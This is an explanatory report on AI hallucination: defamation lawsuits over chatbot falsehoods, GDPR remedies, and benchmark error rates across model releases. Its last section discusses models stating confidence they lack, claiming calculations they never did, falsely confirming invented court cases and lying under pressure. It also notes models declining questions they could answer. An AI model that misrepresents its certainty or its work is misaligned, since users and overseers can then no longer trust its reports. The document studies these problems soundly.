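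Much of the reasoning depends on what Riehl knew. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a new neighbour sees the same general disclaimer but has no document to check the answer against. Eric Goldman's blog observes that if disclaimers alone defeated liability, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless.

Walters argued that the warnings counted against OpenAI because they proved it knew ChatGPT made false statements. He called ChatGPT "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip" and cited a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he probably trusted its answers "the least of anybody on Earth". This is a good argument against letting a disclaimer excuse everything, but it did not prove fault under American law. Cason classed Walters as a public figure, so Walters had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it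 was false. There was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the statement before Riehl saw it.

Walters also failed to show negligence. He offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he did not rebut an expert who described OpenAI's precautions as industry-leading. Cason refused to accept that releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes is negligent in itself, since OpenAI would then be liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Eric Goldman's blog notes that judging OpenAI by its industry's practice has a drawback, because OpenAI is so dominant that it largely sets that practice.

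Walters also testified that the accusation had not harmed him, and he had never asked for a retraction. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to cases where readers believe the accusation and the victim loses money.

### Robby Starbuck's claim against Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, had complained to Google long before he sued. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) summarises his account, which the court accepted as true only to decide whether the case could continue. In December 2023, Starbuck posted on X that Bard had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

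He sued Google in Delaware on 22 October 2025, seeking $15 million over 22 answers its AI tools gave between 14 August and 17 October 2025. The answers included claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and that he had shot a man in the leg. He alleges that the answers also cited made-up sources.

Google first responded that the claims mostly concerned Bard hallucinations it had dealt with in 2023, according to PPC Land, but this does not address the listed statements from 2025. Google later argued that Starbuck had misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled, as Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*. Seventeen of the 22 answers date from the two weeks beginning 14 August, which suggests that somebody was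 testing the tools and lends Google some support. But testing would not make the answers true, and Starbuck also alleges that two people approached him after reading false claims about him.

On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google had relied on the Walters ruling, but Cason made that ruling after the parties had gathered evidence, including what warnings Riehl saw. Adams had no such evidence about Google's disclaimers. Delaware law also does not require a plaintiff to show that a reader believed the statement. OpenAI learned of its error only from Walters's lawsuit, but Starbuck says he warned Google before any of the 22 answers appeared.

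Two of Starbuck's allegations came from Google's own AI, which supposedly admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams called the bias theory "sensational", a word *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) repeats, but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. These admissions deserve little weight without Google's records, because a chatbot can invent a precise number of users and make false claims about its own output, as ChatGPT did when it assured Schwartz that its invented cases were real.

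Starbuck's letters could matter much more, because a company that ignores a specific warning is in a worse position than one that never received it. But Adams had not seen the letters and did not know which false statements they identified. The decision lets the case proceed but does not decide whether Google is liable. There appears to have been no later ruling by early December 2026.

### Other American claims

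Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. It sued Google in March 2025 over false claims that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive sales practices. PPC Land reports that former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after finding the claim through Google. The case moved to federal court, and according to the law firm Haynes Boone, Wolf River asked in July 2025 to have it returned to state court.

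Starbuck had also sued Meta over its chatbot's claim that he took part in the Capitol riot. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot, so no court ruled on the case. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* repeats a Wall Street Journal finding that, as of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

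James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as a murderer serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that did not say so. The television series *Black Bird* is about Keene's attempt to get a confession from a prisoner serving a life sentence, so Google's system may have confused the two men. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene's amended complaint alleges that the false statements were still appearing late that month, more than a year after they began (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

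### Blocking a name and other remedies

In an earlier noyb case, filed in Austria in 2024, OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the data, according to heise online. A name block can work as a filter outside the model that checks the question or the answer against a list of names and stops the reply if it finds a match.

The filter does not change the model that generated the accusation. A misspelled name or a description of the person might get past it, and another product could run the same model without it. The filter can also suppress true information and answers about other people with the same name. Its main limitation is that it protects only people on the list. The model will still tend to make up biographical details when given another unfamiliar name, and the company may hear of the result only if that person complains. The Munich court also recognised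 that false text can reappear after it has disappeared.

noyb found that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching the web for information about people. However, his complaint had been reported around the world, so a search can now find articles explaining that the story is false. A search for another private person would find no such articles. Search can also introduce false accusations, as Keene and Wolf River allege it did.

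Correcting the training data works if the falsehood came from a page that the developer can find and remove, but nobody has identified such a page about Holmen. Fine-tuning the model on the correct facts would help only him, and would add more details of a private man's life to the model. Training the model to decline to answer when it has too little information about a person would be more useful.

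Refusing to answer addresses the cause most directly, because the assistant then invents nothing to fill the gap in its information. But refusals can fail. In Riehl's chat, ChatGPT correctly refused at first, then answered when he entered the link again. Refusing all questions about people would also make an assistant much less useful. A narrower rule would allow an accusation of wrongdoing only if a retrieved page supports it. The system would have to check what the page says, because according to Keene, the overview cited a real article that did not contain the claim.

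### What the accuracy duty demands

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, and be able to show that they comply. A breach can lead to a fine of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

noyb argues that a company can't meet this duty with a disclaimer, or by hiding false information from users while continuing to process it internally, according to BGR. If Datatilsynet agrees, a name block would not be enough. OpenAI could answer that there is no file on Holmen inside the model to correct. As heise online explains, a chatbot can produce a false statement about someone without having stored it. On that view the inaccurate data exist only in the answer, and reliably preventing the answer might be sufficient. The words "every reasonable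 step" also leave room for argument about whether OpenAI must retrain a whole model for one person.

The GDPR's accuracy duty could still help people whom defamation law does not. An American defamation claim requires a statement made to someone other than its subject, and Holmen is the only person known to have received the answer about the murders. Under the GDPR, he can complain without proving that anyone believed the answer or that he lost money. Warnings helped OpenAI in the Georgia case because they affected what Riehl could reasonably believe, but they do not make a false statement about Holmen accurate.

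## Error rates from one release to the next

When noyb complained that ChatGPT had called Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer, OpenAI replied that the answer came from an older version. Google at first gave Robby Starbuck a similar reply about Bard. Such replies are persuasive only if newer versions make fewer errors. On most tests they do, but OpenAI's error rate rose sharply in April 2025, and the apparent size of some later improvements depends on the measure.

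### What developers reported in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two weeks after Mata's lawyers filed their invented cases. In its technical report, OpenAI said GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on the company's own factuality tests, which consisted of deliberately difficult questions. In the launch announcement, it gave the gain as 40%. If both figures describe the same comparison, GPT-3.5 was right a little under half the time and GPT-4 about two-thirds of the time.

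In November 2023 Anthropic announced that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0. It tested the models on complex factual questions that probed known weaknesses of models at the time, and its graders separated wrong claims from admissions of uncertainty. Claude 2.1 was much more likely than Claude 2.0 to say that it did not know. So at least part of the gain came from answering less often, as later happened with GPT-5-mini.

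Each company chose the questions, picked the older model for comparison and graded the answers, and outsiders could not rerun either test. Choosing questions that current models often get wrong can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each fail 20% of all questions, but their failures are unrelated. On a test containing only the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 80%, though neither is better overall. As far as outsiders can tell, neither company's test was this extreme, but the bias also favors the newer model.

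Outside researchers agreed that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5. It accepted far fewer of the invented court cases that Dahl and colleagues asked it about, but it still made up nearly half of the book and article titles that Agrawal and colleagues asked it to generate.

### The rise in April 2025

OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. They did better than o1 at mathematics and programming but worse on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about public figures.

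The first two rows of the table come from the system card for o3 and o4-mini. The other rows follow from those two, assuming both rates are shares of all questions.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Error rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither right nor wrong | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| Correct minus wrong, per 100 questions | 31 | 26 | −12 |

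OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models have less world knowledge. It explained o3's results by saying that the model produces more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more false ones, but added that more research was needed to find the cause.

Per hundred questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. A user who loses nothing by a wrong answer would prefer o3, but o1 is the better model if a wrong answer does more than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

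But OpenAI's explanation leaves open why training a model to reason should make it answer questions about people that it would previously have declined. One possible reason, based on Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading, is that a developer that rewards only correct results teaches a model to attempt every question. OpenAI has not confirmed that this happened with o3.

The New York Times reported that the error rate rose on SimpleQA as well as PersonQA, from 44% for o1 to 51% for o3 and 79% for o4-mini. These results are hard to dismiss because they came from OpenAI, which had commercial reasons to prefer better ones. They are the clearest evidence against a steady decline in error rates, because the same developer's newer models made more errors on the same tests.

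### What changed with GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, one of its main claims was that the models hallucinated less. OpenAI had trained them to search the web more effectively and to make fewer errors when relying on knowledge from training.

In its main comparison, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search on. GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. When GPT-5 used reasoning, its answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain one. Real conversations are a better guide to ordinary use than questions written to be difficult, but only OpenAI can see them, so nobody else can repeat the test.

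Comparing GPT-5 with o3 also made the improvement look larger, because o3's error rate on PersonQA was double o1's. If o3 also made twice as many errors as o1 in real conversations, an 80% cut would leave GPT-5 with 40% of o1's rate, which is still a large improvement but smaller than the published one.

OpenAI also used two public tests from other researchers. LongFact tests long answers about concepts and objects, and FActScore tests biographies. In both, a grader checks each claim in an answer separately. In OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the share of false claims ranges from 0.6% to 5.7% across five models. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, it ranges from 0.8% to 37.7% across seven models, with the highest rate on biographies. According to the system card, the reasoning version of GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, both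 with and without browsing.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) disputes that a rate of about 1% on LongFact means hallucination is nearly solved, because LongFact covers well-documented subjects on which a model has seen a great deal of text. The paper also argues that SimpleQA is too easy for a model that can search. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of the questions correctly, and about 3% of the answers in the answer key are wrong, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress.

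### Long conversations with checked citations

Fan and colleagues published a test called HalluHard in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes the user's follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

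To grade those claims, a program picks out each one, searches for the cited sources, reads their full text, including PDFs, and decides whether each source exists and supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails on either point. Reading the full text catches mistakes that looking up the title would miss. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper required answers that do not change over time.

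Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader checks for software packages, functions and settings that do not exist. An answer containing even one of these is marked as a hallucination.

Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 questions in each of the first three subjects to limit the cost, but all 200 on programming. The results for each model therefore cover up to 1,500 claims in each of those three subjects and 600 programming answers.

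| Model | Average | Programming | Medical guidelines | Research | Legal cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 64.8% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 36.8% | 72.7% | 79.4% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 32.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% |
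| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than GPT-5 in all four subjects, which supports the view that newer releases hallucinate less. Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same developer. The best system in the test, Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a failure rate of 30.2%.

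A true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not contain it, so these percentages do not mean that 30% or 70% of what the models wrote was false. The models without search also had to cite sources from memory, which is difficult even for an expert and encourages invention. The two rows with search are more realistic, because most people who want citations would use an assistant that can search.

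The automatic grader makes mistakes too. When judging whether sources supported more than 120 claims from ten answers, it agreed with the joint verdict of two human graders 87.9% of the time. The two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The grader is accurate enough to distinguish 72% from 59%, but small gaps between models mean little.

### Where search and longer reasoning did not help

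On research questions, web search cut the share of claims with a false or missing reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. It was less effective at making the models describe their sources correctly. Even with search, 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's lacked support in the cited source. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to PDFs, which the models could find but not open, and part of the difference between the models to Opus 4.5's greater use of encyclopedias. Courts have seen the same kind of error in briefs that misquote real cases.

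Search did not reduce hallucinations in two places in the table. With search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. With this many claims and answers, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance, so they are not good evidence that search made the models worse. Search did cut Opus 4.5's rate on medical guidelines by about two-thirds.

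More reasoning had similarly uneven effects. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reason longer also write more detailed answers, which contain more claims that can be wrong.

In the three subjects with citations, hallucinations became more frequent in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the false references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. The models built on their own earlier mistakes, as ChatGPT probably did when it said Schwartz's cases were real. In programming, the rate fell from turn to turn because the follow-up questions became narrower.

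Fan and colleagues added a smaller experiment with 350 short questions to find out when models decline to answer. Some questions were about artworks and papers the researchers had made up, and others were about real but obscure ones. The models declined more often when the item was fictional. They tended to guess about the obscure ones, perhaps because a few mentions in the training data made the name look familiar without supplying the answer.

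### Models that guess and models that decline

A much larger set of short questions shows how differently developers have handled this choice. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and put them to 201 models from 27 developers. A July revision of the April 2026 paper removed 89 ambiguous questions. Many questions ask when an institution opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to recall them.

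On the three most obscure levels, Li calculated conditional hallucination rates, or wrong answers as a share of misses.

| Models | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 98–99% |
| Google's smaller Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% |
| Claude models, on average | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini | 3–4% |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 in April 2025 and the GPT-5 models four months later. The April models almost never declined to answer, while the small GPT-5 models nearly always declined when they didn't know the answer.

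Li's results also suggest that better knowledge contributed little to this change. GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 with reasoning answered 77.2%, 76.9% and 76.5% of the questions correctly, averaged over the seven levels. Among 100 models with published sizes, released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did not store significantly more facts than older ones of the same size. A model ten times larger scored about 16 points higher. If that holds generally, a developer that wants fewer errors without using search has to build a larger model or train its model to decline more often.

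Declining more questions can lower a model's accuracy, as happened with two of Anthropic's models. On questions at the fifth level, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the time and its successor, Sonnet 4, 85%. Sonnet 4's overall accuracy was 51.1%, against 72.6% for the older model. If Sonnet 4 had at least as many facts as 3.7 Sonnet, it declined many questions that it could have answered correctly. Li infers this from the older model's results and cannot test it directly.

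The wording of the questions probably made it easier for models to decline to answer. All 345 questions about researchers included an instruction to say so if the model did not know the person, and Moon found that giving small models an explicit option to abstain greatly changed their behaviour. Two outside readers of an early version found that Li's scoring did not match the published description. Li then dropped the penalty for wrong answers from the main score. The change affected the paper's estimates of model size more than its counts of wrong answers and refusals.

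GPT-5-mini's results depend heavily on the task. It and GPT-5-nano both have conditional rates of 3–4% in Li's test. The version in OpenAI's system card had a rate of 33% on SimpleQA, and 75.9% of GPT-5-mini's output failed the check on HalluHard. The HalluHard figure is not strictly comparable with the others because it counts claims and programming answers instead of missed questions. A model that declines a short question about an obscure bridge may fill a long answer with unsupported statements, because a long answer has no single point at which to decline. A low rate on short questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will be reliable when it writes a legal brief.

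### AA-Omniscience at its launch

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has used one test to track hallucination across many releases. Its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announced the test in November of that year. The test measures the knowledge stored in a model with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from tax to programming libraries. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. The overall score runs from −100 to 100.

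Only three models scored above zero: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. The others gave more wrong answers than correct ones. Grok 4 gave the most correct answers, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5 and Gemini guessed so often that their wrong answers cancelled out most of that advantage.

Anthropic's models had the lowest conditional hallucination rates. Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's small model, had the lowest of all, at 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both figures). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 had rates of 48%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had more than three times Haiku's rate, which puts both at around 80% or above.

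In October 2026, the company removed test questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. This change alone lowers most models' scores. The company has also published 10% of the original questions, so developers may have trained on them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows no evidence of this. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

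By December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest conditional rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B came third, at 8%. It is a very small model, so its high rank reflects how rarely it guesses rather than broad knowledge.

The conditional rate rose in other releases. Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 50%, up from 36% for the previous Opus model. Opus 5 did not necessarily give more wrong answers, because the rate covers only the questions a model misses. Its total would be lower if it missed over 28% fewer questions than the previous model.

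### How a model can improve while its hallucination rate rises

The conditional rate can be misleading, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shows. The model led the AA-Omniscience ranking in December 2026 with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers made up about 57% of the questions it did not answer correctly, though rounding in the published figures means the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

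The table compares Fable 5.2 with two models from the November 2025 ranking. GPT-5 missed 61% of questions, and 81% of those misses were wrong answers rather than abstentions. For Opus 4.1, the share was 48%. That figure and a net score just above zero imply that correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions each made up about a third of its results.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
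|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about a third | 39% | 79% |
| Error rate | about a third | about 49% | about 12% |
| Declined or partly answered | about a third | about 12% | about 9% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 48% | 81% | about 57% |
| Net score | just above 0 | about −10 | 67 |

Fable 5.2 has a worse conditional rate than Opus 4.1. But a user who asked both models the same questions would get far fewer wrong answers from Fable 5.2, because it answers correctly much more often. The questions it still doesn't answer correctly are presumably among the hardest, and it guesses at more than half of them.

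Both figures are useful, but the conditional rate matters most for obscure subjects that few models know well. Someone who uses Fable 5.2 only for these subjects would find it less reliable than its 12% error rate suggests.

The comparison with GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 is approximate, because those models answered the original questions and Fable 5.2 answered the revised set. The revision probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was. If most models had got the removed questions right, Fable 5.2 would have been even more accurate on the old test.

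Gemini 4 Argon reached its low rate differently. Its conditional rate was 4%, so it answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly. Its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 64, so it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. Fable 5.2 therefore gives at least 13 more correct answers per hundred questions than Argon, and at least 8 more wrong ones.

Which model a user prefers depends on how serious a wrong answer is. If each wrong answer loses one point, Fable 5.2 scores higher. If each loses three, as it might when somebody is checking a medicine or a court citation, Fable 5.2's score falls to about 43. Gemini 4 Argon would then score higher, at 44, even if it answered only half the questions correctly.

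### Easy questions asked repeatedly

In most of these tests, a model gets each question once. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of whether models get easy questions right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in groups of four similar ones. In one prompt, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

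The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. Small error rates compound under such a rule, so a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time, if its errors are independent.

Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the exam, with 92.4%. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that none of Google's models came first, so the company does not seem to have designed the test to favor them.

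Kelly and colleagues kept an opening prompt only if at least one of five models from early 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts. They also looked for failures that would seem absurd to a person. The results therefore do not mean that the best model fails 8% of ordinary easy questions. The same kind of selection complicates the developers' figures from 2023, although Kelly and colleagues were trying to find weaknesses.

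The test also has a limited connection with fabrication, since 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture, such as miscounting mugs, rather than inventing a fact. It is mainly useful for showing that one correct answer does not guarantee the next, even on simple tasks. Full Fact saw the same thing when it repeated its questions daily, and Walters could not get ChatGPT to repeat its accusation the next day.

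### Progress by measure and by developer

Progress is clearest in the share of all questions that models answer wrongly. On AA-Omniscience, the leading model's error rate fell from about a third to about an eighth in just over a year, even though the later test was harder. Much of this drop probably came from larger models storing more facts, since Li found that knowledge grows with model size.

The conditional rate has not moved in the same direction for every developer, because it reflects how each one trains its models to handle missing knowledge. Google's lowest rate on AA-Omniscience fell from around 80% or more for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4. Anthropic began with some of the lowest rates, but its strongest models' rates have since risen along with their accuracy. OpenAI's rate rose with o3 and fell sharply with the small GPT-5 models.

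Grounding has improved more slowly. Search removes most invented references, but the best system on HalluHard still failed almost one check in three. Oumi found that correct answers in Google's AI Overviews had less support from their cited passages after an upgrade. HalluHard's published results stop at models from late 2025, so they can't show whether the models that now lead AA-Omniscience describe their sources better.

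## What the failures say about honesty

Newer models give fewer wrong answers than older ones on most tests, yet courts and newspapers have kept reporting fabrications. Both can be true because a list of famous failures doesn't measure how often assistants make things up. The list also doesn't show whether an assistant that invents a court case is mistaken or dishonest. Researchers disagree about that, and they also cite these failures in a larger argument about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend.

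### How an error becomes famous

An error becomes famous only if somebody notices it, can prove it and finds people who care. New kinds of error attract more attention. Mata v. Avianca made two lawyers notorious, but few of the more than 2,300 decisions that Charlotin has since collected are likely to have received as much attention. Funny errors also attract more attention. The advice to put glue on pizza is probably much better known than the AI Overview that gave ranges for liver tests without considering the patient's age or sex, though the second could do more harm.

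A named victim such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen gives reporters a story, and a public record lets them confirm it. Court filings are public, and anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. If ChatGPT invents the same case for a student writing an essay at home, probably nobody else finds out.

These filters also change over time. Invented court cases became familiar after 2023, so each new one was less newsworthy, while judges and opposing lawyers had more reason to look for them. Fewer errors could therefore become famous even as more were found, even if models made errors at a constant rate. Lists of these errors are evidence that a particular failure can occur in a product people already use, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody records all the correct answers or the errors that went unnoticed.

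### More users and fewer checks

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI announced 1.2 billion in September 2026, twelve times as many. Suppose each person asks as many questions as before, and the share of wrong answers falls to a quarter of its old level. Each user then sees a quarter as many errors, but the total number that could end up in a court filing triples (12 × 1/4 = 3). To keep the total constant, the error rate would have to fall to a twelfth of its old level, or to a twenty-fourth if each person also asked twice as many questions.

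Fewer errors can also make people less careful, which offsets some of the benefit. Suppose an assistant is wrong 20% of the time, and its users check 80% of its answers and catch every error in those. They accept four wrong answers in every hundred. If the error rate falls to 5% but users now check only 20% of answers, they still accept four in a hundred.

Experiments confirm that people rely too readily on confident wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how bilingual participants responded to "strengtheners", expressions that make an answer sound certain. On average, they relied on such answers 65% of the time. The paper multiplied the reliance rate by how often each model was confidently wrong to estimate how often a person would rely on a confident error. The estimate was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller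 model.

Dividing those figures by 65% suggests that GPT-4o was confidently wrong roughly 15% of the time and Llama roughly 60%. Even if people relied on every confident answer from GPT-4o, they would accept errors about 15% of the time, still far less often than with Llama. Reduced checking can cancel out a small improvement in accuracy but not one this large, at least when people already check so little.

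*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a preregistered 2024 experiment with 404 participants. When the AI system began an answer with words such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more of the task right. The impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

Checking everything, regardless of wording, is hardly practical. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which almost 90% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking. It also cites evidence that people seek outside confirmation less often when they use AI, and that they tend not to check results that fit what they already believe. Schwartz was in that position because he needed a case that favoured his client.

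*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Participants saw a claim, a model's verdict on it and the model's certainty, and then decided whether to accept the verdict. They could open two passages of evidence with a click. Sixty-four percent opened both passages for every claim, and only three participants opened none. But judging the verdict was their whole task, and the researchers had already found the evidence. Someone who wants a quick answer from a chatbot has less reason to check it and would have to find the evidence themselves.

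None of these results directly shows that people check less as an assistant gets better. Showing that would require raising an assistant's accuracy and measuring whether the same users became less careful. It is still reasonable to expect, since checking takes time and finds fewer errors as accuracy rises.

### Mistakes and lies

*HACK* (2025), a paper on types of hallucination, uses a distinction from Evans et al. (2021). An answer is untruthful if it is factually wrong, whatever the model's internal "beliefs", and dishonest if it does not match those beliefs. So a model can be honest and wrong, like a person who sincerely gives an outdated address.

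Error rates measure only whether a model's statements are true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that many supposed tests of honesty actually measure accuracy. On its own benchmark, which separates the two, larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a falling error rate is not by itself evidence of growing honesty. Leading models also often lied when pressured to, but being pressured to lie is different from being asked for a fact one lacks, so this doesn't prove that fabrications are lies. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly criticizes hallucination research for mostly failing to distinguish a model that is wrong with high confidence from one that is wrong but suitably uncertain.

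The argument for calling a fabrication a mistake rather than a lie is that a liar knows the truth and chooses to say something else. When a chatbot gives the wrong title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, it isn't concealing the right one. A commenter on the essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* compares such errors to a small nephew's mangled account of his day, which is untrue but which nobody would call a lie.

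Fabrications often suit the user, as the fake Varghese decision suited Mata, but this does not require any intention to please. As another commenter argues, a model that makes up a weather report will produce something that looks like a weather report. In the same way, an invented precedent will resemble the one the user requested.

The case for calling fabrication dishonest rests more on the confidence of the answer than on its content. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a student who has not studied but writes an essay on the cotton gin anyway, inventing a historian and a book. The student knows the answer is almost certainly wrong, but is not hiding a better one. Alexander thinks models fabricate in the same way and, like Kalai and colleagues, blames training that rewards guessing.

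Alexander had planned to call the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends objected that the model is giving its real best guess. Even so, a model misrepresents its uncertainty if it has information that its guess is poor and still states the guess as fact. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether models have such information when they fabricate.

### What models represent about their own uncertainty

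The first evidence that a model could hold information about how reliable its answers were came from research on calibration. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) traces this evidence to papers from 2022 onwards, including one by Kadavath and colleagues, that extracted well-calibrated confidence scores from language models. In 2023, OpenAI also found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training. However, an assistant's wording may not convey this information.

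Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) described a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that affects whether it answers a question. A circuit that is on by default leads the model to say it has too little information. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activity representing "known entities" suppresses this circuit, and Claude answers. Claude declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, Claude replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

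This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the signal changed the behaviour, but it doesn't clearly support the charge of dishonesty. According to Anthropic, the circuit can misfire when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. In that case the signal wrongly indicates knowledge, so the model isn't suppressing an accurate warning. This would also explain why the models Fan and colleagues tested guessed more about obscure real papers and artworks than about fictional ones.

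Another example from the same research looks worse for Claude. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate, Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no sign that it had. They call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for giving an answer without caring whether it is true. Their method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so they could have missed a calculation.

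Newer studies train a probe, a simple program that predicts something from a model's internal activity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the probabilities stated by a forecasting model, EF-8B. When the model stated a probability of 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right only 44% of the time. Over 3,020 answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for the stated probabilities and 4.4 for the probe. The model's internal activity therefore contained a better estimate than the one it stated.

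*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found something similar in a model given corrupted input. A probe could detect the corruption, but the model's stated confidence reflected little more than whether the final answer looked plausible. The paper warns that being able to read a model's state doesn't mean one can predict its behaviour. Information a researcher can extract may have no influence on what the model writes.

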